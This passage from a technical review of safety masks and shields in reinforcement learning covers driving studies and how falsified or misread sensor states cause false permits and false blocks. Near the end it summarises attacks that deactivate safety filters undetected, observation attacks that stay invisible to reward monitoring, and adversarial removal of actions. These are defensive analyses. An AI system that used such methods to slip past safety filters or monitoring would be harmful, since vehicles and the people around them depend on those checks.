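They tested the shield in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The required probability of staying safe ranged from 50% to 99%. For Pac-Man, the shield tracked only the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost, which gave 4,624 states. Tracking the coins too could have multiplied that number by up to 2<sup>28</sup>.

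The robust shields met the required probability wherever the program could build them. Shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any robust shield to meet the requirement, as in the version of Pac-Man where moves can slip. With enough samples, the robust shields earned nearly as much as a shield that used the true probabilities.

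The proof is stronger evidence than these tests. Each setting had three training runs, each with 15 episodes to measure safety, and a policy that fails 5% of the time would complete all 45 episodes without a failure about one time in ten. But no number of samples can rule out an outcome that has never occurred, so the proof requires the designers either to know which outcomes are possible or to assume a minimum probability for each. The samples also came from a simulator, so the guarantee holds for a real system only if the simulator has the same probabilities.

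### The cost in reward

A mask does not lower the best return achievable under the safety specification if, in every state the agent can reach, it permits an action that is optimal among policies meeting that specification. An unsafe policy may earn more, but the specification itself rules that policy out, so any other way of enforcing it would also give up the extra return.

Oh and colleagues prove a version of this for safety filters, which replace unsafe actions. They start from the largest set of states in which an agent can stay safe forever. A perfect filter changes an action only if it might take the agent out of this set. If the agent starts inside it, the rewards are bounded and the environment's rules don't change over time, three results follow:

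- The agent stays safe throughout training, whatever it proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges with the filter on.
- A policy that is optimal with the filter is also the best safe policy, provided that the filter stays on in use.

The third result holds because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and turns every other policy into a safe one, so the best return with the filter equals the best safe return. The same reasoning applies to a mask that permits every safe action. A particular algorithm may still fail to find the best policy. Jansen and colleagues warn that shielding can restrict exploration and lead to worse policies, and that accepting a small risk early on may reduce risk later.

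Real masks are also stricter than this ideal. If the designers assume the wet-road figure of 5 m/s² at all times, the car needs 50 m to be allowed to keep its speed, compared with 35 m if they assume 8 m/s². On a dry road, it therefore has to start braking 15 m earlier than necessary. This doesn't hurt performance if the best policy would have slowed down by then anyway, but it rules out any policy that needs to keep that speed with a 40 m gap.

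Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot. In one task the robot drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. The first filter used a neural network to judge whether a state was safe. The second used the simulator to check that the robot could still come to a safe stop after the proposed action. Each method had five training runs.

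The stopping check led to no violations. The network made some errors, but the agents it filtered still had fewer violations than agents trained without a filter or with a cap on average cost. In both tasks, filtered agents achieved at least as high a return as the others. This is good evidence that a filter needn't be perfect to preserve return, though the stopping check had the advantage of predicting the robot's motion with the same simulator that determined it.

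In the circling task, agents with the stopping check learned substantially faster and ended with higher returns than all the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the robot from wasting experience on crashes, because driving faster around the circle takes it close to the wall. The effect was smaller in the goal task, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

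## Safety masks in automated driving

Masking suits lane changing because the agent typically chooses among only four or five manoeuvres, such as changing left, changing right, accelerating or keeping its lane. A program can therefore check every manoeuvre before the agent chooses one, and a separate controller then turns the choice into steering, throttle and braking. Some of the rules are also easy to write down, such as never changing right from the rightmost lane.

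Checking for collisions is harder. "Change left" consists of several movements, so the program has to predict the path the controller will take. The manoeuvre also lasts a couple of seconds, during which other vehicles may brake, accelerate or change lanes.

### Early masks for lane changes

Mukadam and colleagues introduced Q-masking for lane changes in 2017. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as a mask on the action values that a Q-learning network outputs, which lets designers add prior knowledge and constraints to what the network has learned.

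*Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method* (2020) uses a similar mask. If the highest-valued action is a right turn out of the rightmost lane, or would take the vehicle over its maximum speed, the program rejects it and takes the next best. These rules don't involve other traffic. A second mask deals with collisions, but it relies on a setting in the traffic simulator SUMO that blocks unsafe lane changes. A real vehicle would need its own version of that check.

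*DRNet* (2023) combines traffic rules and collision risk in one mask. If the car is in the leftmost lane and closing fast on the vehicle ahead, the mask excludes changing left and accelerating, which leaves three of the five actions. Multiplying the action values by the mask's ones and zeros would be a mistake, because an excluded action would get a value of zero and could be chosen over permitted actions with negative values. The agent also learns from experience outside the permitted set, because the designers wanted it to encounter a wider range of situations.

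*High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek et al., 2018) combined Q-learning with a formal check on the distances to other vehicles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui et al., 2026) describes the procedure, in which the program tests actions in descending order of value and executes the first one that passes. This is equivalent to masking the actions that fail.

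According to Kalweit and colleagues, the 2017 and 2018 systems applied their restrictions when choosing an action but mistakenly left them out of the value update. Kalweit and colleagues' method corrects this and also allows rules that cover a longer period, such as "fewer than two lane changes in 10 seconds" or "change lane only if this raises the car's speed by more than 0.25 m/s over the next 10 seconds". Whether an action meets such a rule depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a network has to estimate the outcome, and the mask is only as reliable as those estimates.

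Other masks depend on forecasts of what drivers will do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) used traffic predictions to restrict what an agent could try at junctions. The guarantees are probabilistic, since a driver may do something that was forecast to be unlikely.

### Predicting every position a vehicle could reach

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, computed every area that the other vehicles could occupy instead of the most likely one. Their agent can change left, change right or continue in its lane. A fourth action, a verified form of adaptive cruise control, keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance and serves only as a fallback. The mask works as follows:

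1. The program excludes any lane change that would take the car off the road.
2. For each surrounding vehicle, a tool called SPOT computes all the areas the vehicle could occupy in each short interval of the next few seconds. It uses the vehicle's physical limits and some traffic rules, such as the ban on reversing on a motorway.
3. A motion planner generates possible paths for each remaining action, varying their duration, final speed and sideways position. It discards paths that the car cannot physically follow and selects the best of the others.
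4. The program adds full braking to the end of the path. The car never carries out this braking. Its purpose is to check that the car would still be able to stop safely after the manoeuvre.
5. If the area covered by the car overlaps with another vehicle's possible area in any interval, the action gets a 0. Otherwise it gets a 1.
6. The agent chooses among the actions marked 1. If there are none, the cruise control takes over.

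The last check and the cruise control provide the fallback that the induction proof requires.

The possible areas grow quickly. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s² will travel between 26 and 31 m in one second, 44 to 64 m in two, and 54 to 99 m in three. In dense traffic, these ranges can cover most of the road, even though nearly all drivers will stay close to the middle of them. Krasowski and colleagues accordingly found that their agent drove more cautiously than people do, especially in dense traffic.

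The assumed limits also affect the result. Krasowski and colleagues define the safe distance between two vehicles as

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2\,a_{\max}} + v_f\,t_{\text{react}}$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, $a_{\max}$ is the maximum braking rate and $t_{\text{react}}$ is the reaction time. They use 11.5 m/s² and 0.32 seconds. A car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s then needs a gap of about 22 m. At 8 m/s² it would need 27 m, and at the wet-road figure of 5 m/s² it would need 37 m.

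### Collisions and progress with and without the mask

Krasowski and colleagues tested the mask on 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German motorways. For each task, they replaced one recorded vehicle with the agent, which had to reach the position where that vehicle had ended up about 12 seconds later. The agent earned 100 points for getting there and lost 100 for a collision, as well as losing points for driving too close to other vehicles. The agents without the mask had the same penalties, so the experiment compares a mask plus penalties with penalties alone.

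The agents used PPO with either an LSTM network, which has a memory of earlier steps, or an MLP network, which does not. The table gives their results on recordings not used in training.

| Training | Testing | Network | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | No mask | LSTM | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| No mask | No mask | MLP | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Mask | Mask | LSTM | 0% | 87.5% |
| Mask | Mask | MLP | 0% | 75.4% |
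| No mask | Mask | Both | 0% | About 87% |

The mask eliminated collisions but reduced the share of goals reached from 97.1% to 75.4%. Krasowski and colleagues call the masked and unmasked agents' ability to reach the goal comparable, which understates the difference. Some goals may have been impossible to reach under the mask, because the original human drivers sometimes broke the safe distance on their way there, and the masked agents never did. They drove at almost the same average speed as the human drivers, so the mask did not make them slow overall.

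Agents that trained without the mask and received it only for the test did as well as the best agent that trained with it. But when Krasowski and colleagues removed the mask from agents that had trained with it, the agents collided in 23% (LSTM) and 27% (MLP) of tests. The researchers explain that these agents had never experienced dangerous situations or the penalties for them.

The agents needed one million training steps with the mask and three million without it. But the mask increased the time per step from 0.112 to 5.46 seconds, because the program had to plan and check a path for every action. Training with the mask therefore took 16 times as long overall.

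The learning update may also have put the masked agents at a disadvantage. Renormalising after masking changes the probabilities of safe actions, and an update that ignores this change is called naive masking. Krasowski and colleagues wrongly assume that these probabilities stay the same when they argue that the mask leaves PPO's objective unchanged.

The zero in the collision column covers only collisions that the agent caused. Krasowski and colleagues excluded the others because the recorded vehicles can't react to the agent and sometimes drive into the back of it. The tasks were also fairly easy, since the original drivers changed lane in only about one in ten recordings. The comparison is good evidence that the mask prevents the collisions it was designed to prevent, but little evidence of how the agent would negotiate with drivers who respond to it.

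Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, extended the approach to lane changes and junctions in cities. Their program checks high-level actions against states from which the car can safely brake.

### Masks that limit changes in steering

Some driving masks have goals other than preventing collisions. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) used masks to stop agents from turning the wheel too abruptly, hoping to make learning faster and driving smoother. The agents trained with PPO in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, and chose a steering value and one of two throttle settings at each step.

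The full set of actions has 11 steering values from -0.5 to 0.5, which makes 22 actions with the two throttle settings. Delavari and colleagues compared it with several smaller sets:

- **Dynamic mask:** the agent keeps all 22 outputs, but the mask permits only steering values within 0.2 of the current one. This leaves 6 to 10 actions.
- **Relative steering:** the agent chooses how much to change the current steering value, from -0.2 to 0.2. This gives 10 actions, and a mask removes changes that would exceed the steering range.
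- **Fixed reduction:** the agent can use only five steering values, from -0.2 to 0.2, which also gives 10 actions.

They trained nine configurations for four million steps and tested each of the five most promising on 11 routes, with five runs per route. The routes included straight roads, single turns, several turns and the complete training route. The table combines each configuration's published success rates into one figure for its 55 runs. Lane deviation is the average distance from the centre of the lane. The training target is 60% of the highest reward any configuration reached.

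| Configuration | Steps to training target | Success in 55 runs | Lane deviation, several turns | Lane deviation, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1.88 million | 64% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Dynamic mask | 2.75 million | 64% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Fixed reduction | 1.41 million | 64% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Relative steering | 1.02 million | 78% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Relative steering, range -1 to 1 | 1.66 million | 36% | 0.52 | 0.40 |

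The dynamic mask kept the car closer to the centre of the lane than the full action set did, but it slowed learning by almost half and did not raise the overall success rate. With the mask, the car succeeded on every straight route but only 25% of single-turn runs, compared with 50% and 75% for the full set. So the study's general conclusion that reducing the action space improves training does not hold for its main mask.

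With relative steering, the agent learned 2.7 times as fast as with the dynamic mask, although both allow the same changes in steering. Delavari and colleagues had kept all 22 outputs in the dynamic mask because they expected it to confuse an agent if one output could mean different steering angles at different times. With relative steering, the same output can lead to different angles, but it always changes the angle by the same amount, which may be easier to learn.

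These differences rest on few independent tests. The agents always took their most probable action during testing, and the success rates of the first three configurations are what one would expect if an agent either succeeded in all five runs of a route or failed in all five. In that case, the 55 runs amount to little more than 11 independent tests. Delavari and colleagues also measured smoothness only through lane deviation, which does not measure how abruptly the car steered.

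None of these masks checks for other vehicles. A limit on steering changes could even hinder the car if it had to swerve suddenly.

Delavari and colleagues also describe a mask by Rudolf and colleagues (2022) that uses fuzzy logic, a way of handling rules with gradual boundaries, to prevent overtaking on the right and cutting off faster traffic. The mask sped up learning in simulated motorway merging.

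### A highway framework that rejects and replaces actions

Yan and colleagues designed their framework for safe and fast highway driving. The agent can accelerate, slow down, keep its speed or change lane. The program checks whether the gaps ahead and behind are large enough in the current lane and in the neighbouring one, then looks up the safe actions in a table with 16 rows, one for each combination of results. For example, if only the gap ahead is too short, the car may slow down or change lane.

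The agent has 11 networks, each trained on a different set of actions. The network trained on all four actions chooses first. If the table rejects its choice, the network trained on the other three chooses. If the table rejects that choice, the network trained on the remaining two chooses. If the table rejects that choice too, the program takes the last action left.

This is action replacement, because the program rejects an action after a network has chosen it. If a single network ranked all four actions, the result would be the same as with a mask. But the networks train independently, so they can rank the same actions differently. The framework also has a soft constraint in its reward. The agent earns more the closer it drives to its desired speed, but nothing while a required gap is too short.

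The table always permits at least one action. When the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and the car can't safely change lanes, the table permits keeping the current speed and marks this action as safe, although no calculation shows that it is. The framework therefore lacks the verified fallback that Krasowski and colleagues use.

Yan and colleagues tested the framework in CARLA against other methods, including the check by Mirchevska and colleagues. In some tests, vehicles in the neighbouring lane could force their way into the agent's lane. The table shows the percentage of test episodes without a collision. The "improved check" is Mirchevska and colleagues' check with the new framework's rules for describing the road and vehicle positions.

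| Test | Q-learning | Original check | Improved check | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaving the highway | 62.1% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 5.0% | 38.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 62.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 95.4% |
| Leaving, forced lane changes | 27.5% | 66.6% | 85.8% | 92.7% |

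In ordinary traffic, where the 2018 check was already almost perfect, the framework's advantage was in completing the task. The vehicle left the highway successfully in 80.2% of episodes with the framework, compared with 42.3% with the original check and 50.2% with the improved one.

With forced lane changes, much of the gain in two of the three tests came from the better rules. One of these rules treats a vehicle near the line between two lanes as relevant to both, because a simpler check could miss a vehicle that is halfway into the agent's lane. This suggests that improving the mask's checks may help more than improving the network that chooses among the permitted actions, though the new rules made no difference in the merging test.

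The framework still had collisions in up to 7.3% of episodes in these tests, and in 13.4% on a road with more than two lanes. The safe distance is meant to allow for a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, but it does not allow for a vehicle that cuts in without leaving enough room. Yan and colleagues report no collisions during training, even with forced lane changes, which is hard to reconcile with the collisions in the later tests. Their conclusion that the method stays free of collisions in both training and use is true only of ordinary traffic.

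### Simulated traffic and real vehicles

Krasowski et al., Delavari et al., and Yan et al. tested their methods only in simulation, though Krasowski et al. used recordings of real traffic. Those recordings gave their program the position of every vehicle. Yan et al.'s program takes the positions and speeds of all vehicles directly from the simulator, and the car's only sensor detects collisions. On a road, cameras and other sensors have to supply this information, and they may miss a vehicle.

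Yan and colleagues' tests were also easier than real motorway driving in some ways. The agent could drive at no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the other vehicles started at 5 to 6 m/s. Stopping distances grow with the square of speed, so a mistake that is harmless at 36 km/h may cause a crash at 120 km/h.

The tests are too short to measure rare failures. Yan and colleagues' framework had no collisions in 1,000 episodes of ordinary multi-lane traffic, but each episode lasted at most 40 seconds. A true collision rate of 0.3% per episode, or roughly one collision every four hours of driving, would still produce no collisions in about one in twenty tests of this size.

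Krasowski and colleagues write that their program needs to run faster before it can help protect learning systems in real vehicles. Yan and colleagues plan to add perception and planning before moving towards road tests.

A vehicle can also combine a learned planner with rule-based checks without a mask, for example by braking instead when the planner proposes an unsafe path. Krasowski and colleagues gave some agents the mask only during testing, which showed that a planner can also work with a mask it didn't train with. But these agents reached fewer goals with the mask than without it, and a real planner might miss even more in traffic where safe gaps are rare.

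## When the mask is computed from a misread or spoofed state

On a real road, a mask has only a perceived state to work from, which is whatever the car's cameras, radar and software report. Masks for physical robots have the same limitation. Delavari and colleagues describe one by Tsampazis and colleagues that forbids driving forward or turning when the sensors detect an obstacle. If the sensors are wrong, the mask is wrong too. This leads to an argument against relying on masks for safety:

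1. An action that the mask excludes has probability zero, however valuable the agent estimates it to be.
2. The program computes the mask from the perceived state.
3. The perceived state can be wrong, either by accident or because someone has manipulated it.
4. So whoever or whatever changes the perceived state can also change which actions exist for the agent.

The premises are hard to dispute. The first is the definition of a mask, the second holds for nearly any safety mask outside a game or simulator, and sensors do make mistakes. It is less clear whether a masked agent is worse off than an unmasked one with the same sensors.

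### False permits and false blocks

Let $s$ be the true state and $\hat s$ the perceived state, and suppose that the rule $m$ is correct. A wrong reading can then cause two kinds of error:

- **False permit:** the mask allows an action that the true state should exclude, so $m(\hat s,a)=1$ but $m(s,a)=0$.
- **False block:** the mask excludes an action that the true state should allow, so $m(\hat s,a)=0$ but $m(s,a)=1$.

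(A faulty rule can cause both errors even with perfect sensors.)

One misreading can produce both at once. Suppose the car is near its exit with another vehicle alongside on the right, but the perception software places that vehicle on the left. The logits are the same as in the earlier example.

| Action | No mask | Mask from the true state | Mask from the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
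| Move left | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0 (false block) |
| Move right | 0.53 | 0 | 0.58 (false permit) |
| Brake | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The wrong mask is slightly worse than no mask, because it excludes a harmless action and renormalisation gives part of that action's probability to the dangerous one.

If a misread or spoofed state makes the mask wrongly block an action, the agent can't choose that action even if its network strongly favours it. If the mask instead permits a dangerous action, the agent can still choose something else, but an agent that trained under a mask may never have learned to avoid the dangerous one. This error has the same effect as removing the mask for one action at one moment.

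Little research has examined the harm these errors cause. Zabounidis and colleagues note that existing methods for learning which actions to eliminate do not measure it.

### A gap of 34 metres read as 40

In the stopping-distance example, the car travels at 20 m/s, covers 10 m per step and needs 25 m to stop. The mask therefore lets the car keep its speed whenever the measured gap is at least 35 m.

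Suppose the true gap is 34 m but the sensors report 40 m. According to the sensors, keeping speed will leave 30 m, which is enough, so the mask permits it. In fact it leaves 24 m. If the car then brakes as hard as it can, its speed at the obstacle is

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 24} = 4 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 14 km/h.

If the next reading is correct, no action passes the check with 24 m left, so the car is in a stuck state and must rely on its fallback. If the reading is still 6 m too long, the mask is computed for a gap of 30 m and permits only braking. The car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s in both cases, so an error that lasts half a second does as much damage as one that persists.

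The same 6 m error would have had no effect at a true gap of 60 m, because the mask permits both actions at 60 m and at 66 m. Close to the threshold, an error of 20 cm can cause a false permit, though the resulting collision would be very slow. If the car fails to detect the obstacle at all, the mask permits keeping speed at every step, and the car may hit the obstacle at 20 m/s.

### Why most blocks can be false

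Suppose there is an obstacle ahead in 1 of every 1,000 steps. The detector misses 2% of obstacles and reports an obstacle in 1% of the steps where there is none. These rates are illustrative. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 steps if the mask blocks "keep speed" whenever the detector reports an obstacle.

| | Mask blocks | Mask permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 98 | 2 (false permits) | 100 |
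| Road clear | 999 (false blocks) | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The mask blocks the action 1,097 times, and 999 of those blocks (91%) are false. The detector is right about 99% of the time, but obstacles are so rare that false alarms outnumber correct detections. Even if it gave false alarms in only 0.1% of clear steps, about half of the blocks would be false.

At two steps per second, 100,000 steps take about 14 hours. The car would brake needlessly about once every 50 seconds and miss an obstacle about once every seven hours, though real errors tend to come in clusters, for example whenever the car passes under a certain bridge. Passengers would not accept that much needless braking, so the designers would probably make the detector less sensitive. If this cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% but raised the miss rate to 10%, false blocks would fall from 999 to 100, but false permits would rise from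 2 to 10.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) measures a similar trade-off in simulation. In one test, an aircraft taxis along the centre line of a runway using a camera, with error rates taken from a real perception network. In another, called Obstacle, an agent crosses a grid of 49 squares but receives only three different readings, so many squares look the same.

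Their shields permit an action if it is safe with at least a chosen probability, given what the agent has perceived. A simple version uses only the current reading, and another also uses earlier readings and actions to estimate where the agent is. For each version, the table shows the setting with the fewest failures, from 200 runs per setting. A run fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state, and it gets stuck if the shield blocks every action.

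| Test | Information used | Failed | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Current reading | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| Taxiing | Current and earlier readings | 35.5% | 15.5% |
| Obstacle | Current reading | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Obstacle | Current and earlier readings | 16% | 52% |

In the taxiing test, the shield that used only the current reading had fewer failures, but no run finished safely. The underlying rule permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent safe if it knows its true state, so both the failures and the stuck runs should come from uncertain perception, not from the rule.

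The trade-off almost disappeared when each reading nearly identified the true state. In a pole-balancing test with such readings, every shield could complete 97% to 99% of runs safely without getting stuck.

Scarbro and Mangal also searched for the most harmful error rates that were still consistent with their data. In the taxiing test, these raised the failure rate of the shield with earlier readings only from 35.5% to 37.5%. Because the search covered only plausible error rates and not invented readings, the test provides little evidence about deliberate spoofing.

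### Would an unmasked policy do better?

A mask can make some sensor errors worse, but it adds nothing to the error when an obstacle leaves no trace in the data. If the camera misses a stopped lorry in this way, an unmasked policy reads the same sensors and has no reason to brake either. The main objection to the argument extends this reasoning to all such errors and places the weakness in the sensors rather than the mask.

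A small error in the measured state can sharply change a masked policy's behavior, because a mask switches abruptly at its threshold. Suppose a mask forbids keeping speed when the measured gap is below 35 m. At 34.9 m, the probability of keeping speed is zero, while at 35.1 m the policy may set it to 0.9. An unmasked policy might change its probabilities only slightly over those 20 cm, although a small, carefully chosen change in the input can also change a neural network's output sharply. Errors that don't cross the threshold leave the mask unchanged, whereas an unmasked policy may respond to any error.

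A yes-or-no mask also leaves no way to weigh weak evidence against large stakes. Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead, too close for the car to brake in time, and the detector gives a 60% probability of a vehicle in the left-hand lane. If the mask uses a fixed threshold and treats anything above 50% as a vehicle, it excludes moving left. The car brakes and hits the lorry, although moving left would have had a 40% chance of avoiding a crash. An agent that compared the expected outcomes would move left, and the relative limit that Jansen and colleagues use would permit it.

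A mask hinders the agent less when the evidence of danger ahead is weak. If the detector gives a 5% probability of an obstacle, the same mask permits both keeping speed and braking. An agent that has learned to be careful can still brake, but one that has learned to rely on the mask may not do so.

A mask follows a predictable rule, so someone who knows that the threshold is 35 m also knows which readings would change the car's behaviour. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) similarly suggest that agents that coordinate to stay within shared safety limits become more predictable and therefore easier to attack. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because every agent they attacked had trained with safety limits.

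These replies assume that the mask and the policy share their sensors. If the mask has its own, it can be the safer part of the system. *Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a car with two layers. The first is Baidu's Apollo 5.0, a complete driving system that relies on neural networks. The second looks for obstacles using a conventional algorithm and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. If the second layer finds an obstacle that the first missed and a collision is likely, it takes over and stops the car.

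The conventional algorithm is useful because engineers can prove when it will work. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which builds on this design, explains that the algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance $x$ that is at least $kx+b$ tall, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can also use this guarantee to calculate a safe maximum speed. For example, if the algorithm is guaranteed to detect a certain obstacle up to 50 m away and the car brakes at 8 m/s², the car can stop in time from 28 m/s, ignoring any delay before it brakes.

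This layer detects objects without identifying them. Its only response is a full stop, which can make the car overcautious. A false lidar reading could also stop the car even when the main system was right.

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) provides some evidence that a safety layer can help against deliberate attacks. Adding a detector and a shield policy reduced the number of unsafe states that an attack could find by at least 22.93% on every benchmark, and average return differed by only 5.78%. Many unsafe states could remain after a reduction of that size, and the paper states that its method has no verifiable guarantee.

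The argument is strongest against a mask that relies on the same camera as the policy. Such a mask can block useful actions by mistake, and it offers no protection when the camera misses an obstacle.

### Analogous incidents on the road

Several road incidents resemble false blocks or false permits, although nothing in the published accounts indicates that any of the vehicles used a reinforcement learning agent with a trained or hand-written action mask. The incidents show what can happen when software overrides normal driving, or fails to, because of what it perceives.

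The largest case involves cars that braked unexpectedly. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. The opening record, NHTSA (2022), lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. The investigation covered 695,000 cars when the agency closed it in June 2026. The closing record, NHTSA (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 incidents from the manufacturer, with some overlap between the two. It lists no crashes or injuries.

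The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released a software update in early 2022 to address the problem. Reports fell from 300 when the investigation began to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 so far in 2026, according to agency figures in TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). The agency also found that the cars had stayed in their lanes and had not slowed enough to cause a collision with the vehicle behind.

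If a mask falsely blocked "keep speed", the driver would feel this kind of braking. But a complaint about unexpected braking does not establish that the car misread the road. The case suggests that false blocks can be very common without causing crashes, and that a software change may reduce them. It does not show whether the change made the cars more likely to miss real obstacles.

Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the agency opened an investigation in September 2026 into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. In the five crashes, cars hit stopped vehicles, killing three people and injuring 11. If the software failed to detect the stopped vehicles, it made the same kind of error as a mask that falsely permits "keep speed" with an obstacle ahead. The opening of an investigation does not establish that the software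 failed in this way, and the driver or another part of the system may have been at fault.

People can also trigger such errors on purpose. In 2020, Nassi and colleagues showed that driver-assistance systems could mistake projected images for real obstacles. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco used traffic cones to stop robotaxis. Those cones were real, so the cars may have perceived them correctly, but the rule for responding to a cone did not account for someone using one to stop the car.

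*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) studies this kind of weakness in the planning software of automated vehicles. It looks for situations in which a planner becomes so cautious that the vehicle fails its task, for example by stopping permanently short of its destination. The paper treats these failures as a form of denial of service, the term for attacks that make a system unusable instead of taking it over. It adds that overcautious behaviour had already been seen in vehicles from Waymo, Uber and Volvo, disrupting both the service and other traffic.

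Designers choose braking as a fallback because a needless stop is usually less dangerous than a missed obstacle. But with this fallback, someone who can cause false blocks can fairly reliably stop the vehicle.

### Attacks on what an agent observes

Most research on deliberate attacks deals with agents that have no mask. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they interfere with the state, the action, the reward or the model. An attack on a mask through the sensors would combine the first two, because a false state would change which actions the mask allows.

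In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained to respect safety limits could become unsafe when an attacker altered their observations, while still earning as much reward as before. Someone monitoring only the reward would therefore miss the attack.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested whether an attacker could succeed without access to the agent's network, using only recordings of safe behaviour. The table shows the average number of steps per episode that broke a safety limit, at the largest observation change reported for each task. Episodes lasted up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in the MetaDrive driving simulator.

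| Task | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car, circular course | 1.1 | 125 |
| Car, straight course | 0.1 | 257 |
| Drone, circular course | 0.2 | 55 |
| Drone, straight course | 0 | 256 |
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 12 |

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 with random noise of the same maximum size. The attack altered data inside the perception software without tampering with the camera's input, so it shows what could happen after someone had broken into the system.

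None of these agents had an action mask. The robot and the agents in the car and drone tasks trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which puts a soft constraint on average cost. The MetaDrive agent also had a filter that adjusted its speed after the policy chose an action, which is closer to a hard rule. This agent broke its speed limit on far fewer steps than the others did, but the changes to its observations were also much smaller, so the result doesn't show whether the filter helped.

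These results support the objection that unmasked policies have the same weakness. They also weaken the claim that a mask is easier to attack because its rule is predictable, since recordings alone let Fan and colleagues predict a policy well enough to attack it.

Zhu and colleagues studied groups of agents, some of which received false observations. In one simulated task, six agents use robotic hands to turn an object together. With three of them misled, the safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4 for one training algorithm and from 66.1 to 129.8 for another, while the reward rose slightly for both. All four algorithms they attacked limit expected cost, and the paper does not describe any of the agents as masked. The attacker also had full access to the agents' networks, which is a strong assumption.

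No one appears to have published an experiment that falsifies the sensor readings used to compute a trained agent's action mask. Two studies come close, in different ways.

In *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, Arnström and Teixeira (2024) falsified the readings used by a safety filter based on projection. They consider the filter deactivated if some action is safe for the estimated state but unsafe for the true one, which is a false permit. In a simulation of a simple moving object, false readings made the object appear further from danger than it was, so the filter would accept unsafe actions. A standard alarm for abnormal readings did not detect the attack.

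Even if the mask wrongly permits an unsafe action, the controller still has to propose it. Arnström and Teixeira don't study that step. A learned agent might propose the action without any further attack. The car near its exit, for example, already favours moving right, so it will probably do so if the mask wrongly permits the move.

In the other study, the attacker changes the mask directly instead of the readings. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained an adversary to remove legal actions from one player in small poker games, always leaving at least one. To the player, each removal is the same as a false block. The table shows the player's average result per hand. States are the different situations the player can face.

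| Game | States | Nothing removed | Random removal | Chosen removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | About 50 | -0.10 | -1.17 | -2.57 |
| Leduc-5 | 389 | -0.15 | -0.60 | -2.74 |
| Leduc-10 | 1,496 | -0.18 | -0.68 | -3.19 |
| Leduc-20 | 5,531 | -0.09 | -0.63 | -3.00 |

Kujur reports that chosen removals did up to 4.8 times as much damage as random ones. That figure is the ratio of the raw results in the last row, and the ratio of losses relative to normal play is about 5.4. Chosen removals also did more damage in a separate Leduc test where both methods affected the same number of states (-2.32 versus -1.03), so the number of actions removed doesn't fully explain the difference.

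Kujur estimates the cost of forcing a single action as

$$\rho(s)\,\left[Q(s,a_{\text{best}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{forced}})\right]$$

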